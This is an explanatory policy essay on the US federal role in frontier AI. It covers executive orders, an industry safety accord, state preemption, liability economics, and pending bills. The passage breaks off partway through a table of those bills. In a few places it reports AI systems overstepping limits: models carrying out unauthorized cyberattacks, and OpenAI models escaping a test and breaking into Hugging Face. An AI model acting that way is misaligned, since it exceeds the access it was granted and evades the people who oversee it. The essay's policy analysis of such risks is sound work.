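# Hands-off or active: the US government's role in frontier AI, and the case for tracking it either way

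## The question, and how US policy reached this point

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, a handful of companies build them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm was formerly xAI. Two years ago, most people knew them as tools for looking things up and making pictures. Current systems work through long technical problems with little help, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

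Americans disagree about what the federal government should do about frontier AI companies. Some want it to leave them alone, some want a few light rules, and some want it to require tests or permission before release. A separate argument holds that the government has to know what the companies are building and be able to use AI itself, whichever view is right. If that argument is correct, much federal work could go ahead before anyone settles the disagreement.

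The government now gets most of its information about frontier AI from the companies that build it. A developer holds the model, its training records and the logs of its activity, and may use the model internally for some time before outsiders have access. Outsiders can test a released product, but that tells them little about a stronger, unreleased model. Developers also do much of their own safety testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so the company publishing the results often has a product to sell. Federal evaluators get greater access mainly when a company agrees to it.

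Even developers may be becoming less able to understand their own models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that as models grow more powerful, it gets harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do. Her institute wants compulsory audits, so she has a stake in the dispute.

### The range of positions

A hands-off government makes no rules specific to AI and relies on existing law and the market. Under existing law, a company that deceives its customers about an AI product still answers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. A light-touch government adds narrow or voluntary measures but does not approve models. An active government puts binding duties on frontier developers, such as audits, tests or approval before release.

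These positions lie on a scale, and the active ones vary so widely that someone can favor audits without favoring any of the stricter measures. Purser's institute would require audits of every frontier developer. Licensing goes much further, because nobody may develop or release a model without government permission. Senator Bernie Sanders and a new campaign group called Irreplaceable go further still. Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, and Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to halt.

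The scale also does not settle whether federal law should displace state law, which is known as preemption. People want a single national rulebook for opposite reasons, depending on how strict they expect it to be. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 1 December panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, asked for one consistent standard that companies could follow in all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

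A government can track AI, regulate it or use it without doing the other two, though the three are easy to confuse. Tracking means collecting and analyzing information on what frontier systems can do, who builds them and what goes wrong. Regulating means telling developers what they must or must not do, and using means that agencies put the systems to work themselves. In June 2026, for instance, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That policy concerns what agencies buy and field, and it would make sense under almost any view of regulation.

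These categories overlap. A law requiring developers to report incidents would be a regulation, even though it produced only information, and a federal contract can carry conditions that work much like rules. So a consistent hands-off advocate might accept voluntary tracking but object to mandatory tracking.

Four federal bodies do most of the relevant work:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models and serves as industry's main contact in government.
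- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, which gives it unusual expertise in hacking.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, defend their systems.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes the rules that agencies follow when they buy and use AI.

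CAISI's name has changed more than its role. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same as before. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, gives it a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

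### From the Biden order to the midterms

President Joe Biden signed the first broad federal policy on advanced AI, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to the government, though it also required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending that requirement. Every later executive order on AI has the same weakness, since a new president can revoke it with a signature.

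The administration set out its replacement on 23 July 2025 in its AI Action Plan, a roadmap for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Trump issued three executive orders with it, listed in Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. They sped up data center construction, promoted exports of American AI, and required agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. None of the orders addressed how developers should test frontier models.

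Meanwhile, the states were writing their own AI rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans in Congress had tried to stop the states with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the budget bill.

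After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws by statute, Trump tried to do so by executive order. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the National Law Review reported some months later that the Commerce Department's evaluation had stalled, along with related work at the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission.

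On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comment on a statement that federal regulation preempts some state AI laws where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast observed in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that none of the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws was a statute. The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado, facing suits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled.

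The White House made its own request to Congress on 20 March 2026, in a four-page legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended using existing agencies rather than creating a new AI regulator, and its recommendations were not binding. In a summary for the Associated Press, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology listed the framework's requests as protecting children, keeping electricity costs from surging, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship, and educating Americans in using AI. His list did not include testing the most capable models.

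Within weeks it had become the main subject. Anthropic had previewed a model called Mythos, which raised fears about how quickly attackers might exploit software flaws. According to the National Law Review, press reports in early May said the administration was considering requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Such a rule would clearly have been an active policy, and the administration had spent more than a year arguing for the opposite. This suggests that a single model can move even committed opponents of regulation some way toward it.

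The order Trump signed on 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", provided for a classified process to benchmark models' cyber capabilities. It kept the language about reducing burdensome regulation and called for working "collaboratively with the private sector" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described it as an important step, Fortune (2026) reported, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it with reservations.

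Industry then made its own commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that break into systems they should not enter. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported.

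The accord is voluntary. It names no government auditor or common test method, and it leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves in regular meetings. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This is a light-touch posture, close to hands-off. The accord is less useful for tracking than it might seem, because the auditors' findings go to the company's board and none of the four layers passes them on to a federal agency.

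On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows. For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, so Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and the administration's programs to promote Super Intelligence are about different things.

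On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

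The force's assignment bears directly on tracking. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027, though TechRadar notes that the White House may extend the work or move it elsewhere. The force must also review how companies now report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, so some changes could come without a new law.

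The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases, focusing on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. It too will advise on legislation, provided the proposals avoid "burdensome regulation".

By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. They will take control in January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

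Those margins do not let Democrats regulate AI alone. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. In early December, the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. But a committee majority can issue subpoenas without the president's consent, and WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and document requests to find out how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Congress may well learn more about frontier AI in 2027 without passing any legislation.

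### What binds a frontier developer today

Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI law. No federal statute now requires frontier developers as such to meet safety standards, undergo continuous independent evaluation or report incidents, which is why all three requirements are among the leading proposals in Congress. An executive order does not fill this gap by itself, because it directs federal agencies and can bind a private company only where a statute gives the president that power.

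Most of the law that binds AI developers is general law. The FTC already applies consumer protection rules to companies' claims about AI, including safety claims. Civil rights law covers discriminatory outcomes, although much of the responsibility falls on whoever deploys the system. Congress has also passed a few narrow statutes, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. State laws also apply unless a court has set them aside.

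Companies that sell to the government take on additional obligations through their contracts. One is the neutrality rule of July 2025. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the national security memorandum of June 2026 also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. A developer can avoid these terms by not selling to the government.

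Some of the accord's promises now have deadlines. After meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Missing those deadlines would not itself break federal law, but if a company had told the public it was complying, the FTC could conceivably treat that as deception.

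## The case for a hands-off or light-touch government

Few people on this side of the debate want the federal government to do nothing. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation, yet he has repeatedly asked Congress to pass an AI law, one that would mostly restrain the states. According to R Street's *Testimony in Review*, which summarizes his September 2025 statement to a House subcommittee, he wants Congress to preempt state rules on frontier labs and models, along with state audit requirements aimed at algorithmic bias. He also wants a standing working group, led by CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to sort out other conflicts between federal and state policy.

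Some libertarians come closer to wanting no new rules at all. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks both parties' AI bills. One bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before release. On Reason's reading, the department could then nationalize the technology if it thought certain disasters were likely enough. Reason objects that fewer people will advance the technology if the government can take any company whose product is too good. This objection to seizure would be much weaker against a bill that only required the reports.

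Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, would both accept a few federal rules but oppose more, for many of the same reasons as Thierer.

### The internet precedent

Thierer's default rule is permissionless innovation. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* explains that under this rule, people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. The precautionary alternative requires a developer to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it.

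The main evidence for the rule is the internet. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. The following year the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce based on the principle that the private sector should lead. Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, urged Congress to build a national AI policy on its earlier "winning bipartisan vision". Londoño argues in Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that no lawmaker 30 years ago foresaw today's online retail or the many small businesses that depend on it, so stricter rules written then could easily have prevented them.

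In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, a statement to a House committee, Thierer uses Europe as the counterexample, claiming that it "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". This is hard to test because Europe also has less venture capital than the US and a market split among many languages, and either could explain much of the gap.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball agreed that a deregulatory approach had worked for computers, software and the internet, but thought AI different enough that the country should not blindly repeat it. He wrote this in April 2026, just after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, whereas no company in the 1990s had withheld a web browser for fear of harm to banks and power plants.

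The internet precedent also involved a good deal of government. Federal agencies paid for the early network, and Congress passed Section 230. But officials mostly didn't make people ask permission, so the history is better evidence against licensing than against collecting information. Permissionless innovation also has an exception for concrete, near-term threats, and someone has to determine whether a given model falls under it, either by taking the developer's word or by testing the model. So Thierer's rule seems to need some tracking to work, although the tracking could be voluntary or private.

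### What regulators do not know

Because frontier models are general-purpose, a single regulator would have to understand every field that uses them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, says a model that helps radiologists read scans raises different questions from models doing other work. It therefore praised the White House's March framework for relying on existing agencies, which already know their industries.

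The technology also changes faster than Congress writes laws. The Colorado Politics opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026) argues that Congress will never write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with frontier systems.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a powerful system. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer wrote that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expected the rule to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies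 doing only the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

The bill's wording gives him some support. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

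But the government's limited understanding of frontier AI is a poor reason not to learn more. Congress often legislates after a shock, whether or not it understands what happened, and better information beforehand would probably lead to better bills. The Colorado Politics article reaches roughly this conclusion. It recommends that Congress set lasting principles and leave the testing methods to NIST, with stronger expectations for the most advanced models.

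Of all the hands-off arguments, this one supports tracking most directly. If officials know too little to write good rules, they also know too little to tell when no rule is needed. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, James Pethokoukis (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, argued that May that Mythos had changed the political debate but not the right answer. He opposed an approval process like the one for drugs, but the report card he favored would still require someone to evaluate AI.

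### What rules cost, and who pays

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examines how the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, affected new apps. It uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps entering it fell by half in the following quarters.

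The authors then modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. In the model, the law lowers long-run total app use and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third each. The loss is so large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when half as many developers launch apps, the market loses some future hits along with the failures.

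Even for apps, other changes to the app store could account for part of the drop, because the law took effect across the whole European market at once and the study relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after. The study also estimates only the law's costs, not the value of the privacy that users gained, so it does not show whether the law was worthwhile.

The numbers carry over poorly to frontier AI. An app can be the work of one person, for whom a few thousand dollars of legal advice may decide whether to launch at all. Frontier developers spend billions, and recent bills aim at the largest companies:

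| Proposal | Who falls under it |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the prior year |
| FRONTIER Act, strictest tier | Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |

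The figures come from AI Central's *Free to Build*, Broadband Breakfast, and Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A new company would pay little under any of these bills until it was already large. Rules for frontier developers are also too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on market entry, as Janssen and her coauthors did for apps.

The mechanism may carry over, since a fixed cost always weighs more on a small company than on a big one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accuses Anthropic's chief executive of seeking rules that only rich companies could meet. That may be true of some rules, but the thresholds address much of the complaint, and a rule that suits an incumbent can still be a good one. Amuse on X, which is written under a pseudonym, raises the more specific worry that if the law requires outside assessments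 and only three firms qualify to carry them out, a nine-month queue would have the same effect as a ban.

Informal systems can also discourage companies from entering the market. In an essay excerpted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, Pethokoukis criticizes the present national security reviews, which can hold up a model with little public explanation. He calls that dicey for a wealthy frontier company and impossible for a start-up releasing an open model (one that anyone can download). The burden therefore depends heavily on whether a company has to wait. Filing a report while development continues is far less of a burden than delaying a finished product, so this argument allows for tracking as long as release does not depend on it.

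### Whether existing law is enough

Most harmful uses of AI are already illegal, which is another argument for a light touch. Consumer protection and civil rights rules cover AI, and criminal law applies to someone who uses a model to break into a bank. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" and expects existing law and businesses themselves to resolve most ordinary problems.

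Yet Ball also thinks existing law is often terrible because it is confusing, overbroad or out of date. He particularly dislikes judges and juries second-guessing how a company designed its algorithms, and he thinks American tort law, the law on compensation for harm, is heading that way. So relying on existing law may not produce a light touch, because a developer could escape a federal rulebook and still face years of lawsuits with unpredictable results. Liability also mostly works after the damage is done, which matters more as the possible damage grows.

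To win a case under existing law, a prosecutor or an injured customer has to show what the model did and often what the company knew, and the developer holds most of the relevant records. People who want to rely on courts instead of regulators therefore have reason to want developers to keep logs and disclose serious incidents.

Government testing could complicate liability for false safety claims. In August 2026, the Cato Institute's Londoño asked whether a company that made such a claim could still be liable if the government had approved its model. A testing body could reduce that risk by publishing what it measured and stating plainly that a test is not an approval.

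### The race with China

The argument about China has had the most visible effect on federal policy. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier AI. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports his reason as being that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want the order to endanger that lead. The order he signed on 2 June asked companies to share certain models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. AI Central reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the White House shelved it after lobbying by Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Commercial interests and concern about China both favored a less demanding order, and it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

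Jay Clayton, the head of the new Super Intelligence Force, made the case to the Wall Street Journal by saying that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Thierer gave more detail in April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American observers with a strong and cheap model. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “DeepSeek”*, he described several Chinese releases within two months, including a Tencent model that beat some American models on many benchmarks. He also reminded Congress that the Chinese Communist Party aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. If competitors move that fast, a few months of federal review could be enough for the United States to lose its lead.

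The race argument is strong against a pause in training but rather weak against a short test before release. A company waiting 30 days for a review can train its next model in the meantime, so the delay mainly affects its customers and revenue. A rule that stopped training would set the company back much more.

Winning such a race also takes more than speed. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), published in the national security publication Lawfare, argued that American dominance will also require breakthroughs in understanding, testing and securing frontier models. A lead does little good if China can steal the leading model, or if customers abroad cannot trust it. To stay ahead, the government also needs to know how far ahead the US is, which means measuring both American and Chinese models. The race is therefore a reason for officials to track more,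 particularly if they can do so without delaying releases.

### Discretion and disfavored companies

Londoño worries mainly about what officials might do with power over models. Under the June order, the director of the NSA helps decide which models qualify for scrutiny and which partners get early access. Londoño told CBN that the order was a step in the right direction, but that so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" and could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The White House said at the time that it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation.

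Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States, and Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and been assured that it was safe. The government's concern came from another private company's claim that users could get around the model's safeguards. The government relied on verbal evidence, gave no report of an expert evaluation, and lifted the controls after private talks. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

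Anthropic was already at odds with the administration before the export controls. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Trump told agencies in February to stop using the company's technology, after a contract dispute with the Pentagon over limits on weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon also labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued and won a permanent ruling against one designation, which a court found to have constitutional and procedural faults. An appeals court let a second designation stand, so the Pentagon can still remove the company's products from its systems. The briefing dates the export controls from 12 to 30 June.

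This does not prove retaliation. Officials may have had a real security concern, and the models returned with new safeguards. Still, Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no clear route of appeal, which would be a problem even if every official acted in good faith. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The next day, Londoño (2026) warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that such powers have few clear limits and put constitutionally protected expression at risk.

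The episode is awkward for the pure hands-off position because the administration used export and procurement powers it already had, and declining to pass AI rules leaves those powers in place. Londoño recognizes this and says an approval system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which he opposes, would at least give reasons and allow appeals. He proposes a statute that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight.

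The most serious hands-off objection to tracking itself is also about government discretion. An agency that learns a model's weaknesses gains leverage over the company, and companies may share less if they expect sanctions to follow. Londoño nevertheless supports CAISI's voluntary testing, which he described in the Washington Examiner as an "early alert system" that lets an independent party check companies' safety claims. But in August he objected to a framework in which outsiders know neither the tests nor the results.

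Publishing every detail of a cyber test, for example, could help attackers. But an agency could publish its general criteria and summary results while keeping the dangerous details secret. It would also help if the people running the tests had no power to punish the companies they test.

### Ball's case for a few rules

Ball disagrees with the no-new-rules camp over Mythos. The model did not surprise him, since its abilities were about what one would expect from its size and training, and people had predicted expert-level hacking for years. But such a model is both a weapon and a useful product. Businesses across the economy need access to models like it, yet officials cannot treat them as ordinary software. He rejects nationalization because he thinks the companies would lose their dynamism and their access to global talent and capital, and he rejects licensing partly because it would concentrate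 too much power.

His alternative has three parts. Under a national standard modeled on the laws of California and New York, developers would disclose how they handle the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that act autonomously for long periods. The government would fund CAISI and other agencies to test frontier models for national security risks. Private organizations would inspect the largest developers to check that their safeguards match their public claims. He names Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples.

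Private verifiers would give the government access to expertise without a large new bureaucracy, and no single body would control the industry. In Ball's plan, they could also answer federal officials' questions about national security, whereas the auditors in the September accord report to company boards.

Private verifiers may depend financially on the companies they audit, which is an old problem in finance too. A column in The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and it alleges personal and funding ties between Anthropic and METR. The column is openly hostile to Anthropic, so its account of those ties needs checking. The FRONTIER Act tries to address the problem of dependence by having the Commerce Department license verifiers for the largest developers. The Government Accountability Office,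 which audits federal programs for Congress, would also examine the market's capacity and independence each year. Both jobs require people in government who can recognize a poor evaluation, so private verification reduces the need for federal expertise but doesn't remove it.

### What Cato asked of the new Congress

Republicans were already divided on federal rules before the midterms. Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

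Writing for Cato ten days after the elections, Londoño (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that this division leaves room for a light bill, because Democrats want heavy regulation but need a bill that can survive Trump's veto. He asked for narrow bills instead of one sweeping law, limits on the executive's power over AI companies, a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, and a judge's involvement before the government could shut down a model. A month earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) had said that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, provided it preempted state law.

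These proposals go further than Thierer's, since they allow for the possibility that some models are dangerous enough to shut down. They also address the discretion problem directly. But a hearing before a judge takes time, and a model that is attacking other systems may do a lot of damage in a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could impose emergency restrictions first and face review afterward, which is faster but leaves more room for abuse.

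Someone would have to be able to tell whether a model had crossed Cato's threshold. A judge deciding on a shutdown would also need evidence, and today most of it would come from the developer or from the agency asking for the shutdown.

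## The case for an active government

Supporters of binding rules mostly accept that rules cost money and that officials make mistakes. They argue that having no binding rules is worse, because a frontier developer left to itself has reason to take risks whose harms would fall on other people.

### What a developer stands to lose

The economic argument starts from the fact that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer has assets worth A, and one of its models has probability p of causing harm H. When H is smaller than A, courts can in principle make the company pay for everything, so it has reason to take the whole risk seriously. When H is larger than A, the company goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. The company's expected loss is then p × A, while society's is p × H. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by the legal economist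 Steven Shavell.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safety measure costing $2 billion would halve that chance.

| Illustrative figures | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss at 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
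| Benefit of the safety measure | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

A measure that costs $2 billion would bring society $5 billion in benefits but the developer only $0.5 billion, so a company that looked only at its balance sheet would skip it. Such a company buys safety only when the cost is below the drop in probability times A, while society would want it at any cost below the drop in probability times H. In this example, the company would turn down any measure that halved the risk for between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, even though society would be better off with it.

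Executives also care about their reputations, their freedom and their lives, none of which appears in A. The argument is also weaker for smaller disasters. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main bipartisan bill, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies in its strictest tier have taken in over $5 billion in three years, and most of them could probably pay a $1 billion judgment. The gap is widest for harms in the hundreds of billions, or for a small lab with a powerful model and little money. Yet the bill puts the most duties on the richest developers, who are best able to pay. The likeliest defense of this approach is that the richest developers also train the most capable models, so H is larger for them.

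Stricter liability or compulsory insurance might narrow the gap without a regulator, but neither would fully cover the largest disasters. Strict liability would help victims win in court because they would not have to prove carelessness, but it would not give the company more money to pay them. Compulsory insurance would add the insurer's money, and a good insurer charges careless customers more. But an insurer would have to estimate p for a disaster that has never happened, and no private insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments required reactor operators to carry insurance and pay into a shared pool, but also capped their liability, which leaves the public to bear the remaining cost of the worst accidents.

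In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents, when a company can still afford to pay, and set them high enough to cover the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. This could work if small accidents usually come before big ones and if courts can estimate a harm that did not occur.

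Congress has bills of this kind too. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would both let victims of AI-enabled hacking sue. Liability and regulation can coexist. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsors both the CLAIM Act and the FRONTIER Act.

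### Competition and withdrawn promises

If a developer delays a model for more safety work and its rivals don't delay theirs, it loses customers and investors and may soon have less influence over how anyone builds AI. All the companies might prefer that everyone spend more on safety, but each has reason to spend less as long as the others do. A binding rule can solve this problem by applying to all of them at once. An American rule cannot solve it for competition with Chinese developers, however, so the argument is stronger for domestic competition than for the international race.

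Competitive pressure has affected even Anthropic, a company known for its concern about safety. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a rewritten policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise is therefore weakest when competitors are close, as the theory predicts.

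One revised promise doesn't prove that voluntary caution always fails. About six weeks later, Anthropic held Mythos back from general release, though no law required it to. But withholding a product is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training, and Anthropic could reverse either decision on its own.

The administration's June order has much the same weakness, because a company that ignores it faces no legal punishment, only damage to its reputation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu classes the order as soft law, meaning standards that ask companies to behave well without legally requiring it. Officials can write soft law quickly, and companies that help draft a standard are less likely to fight it. But Liu thinks soft law should lead to a statute and warns against leaving it in place indefinitely.

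Statutes can fail too, because an administration that dislikes a law may barely enforce it. But Congress would have to vote to repeal the law, while a company can quickly drop a pledge on its own.

### What the main bills would do

Four proposals in Congress would put binding duties on frontier developers or their models. Three of them exist as bills:

| Bill | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcing body | Maximum penalty |
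|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Publish risk reports; larger developers also undergo audits | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order |
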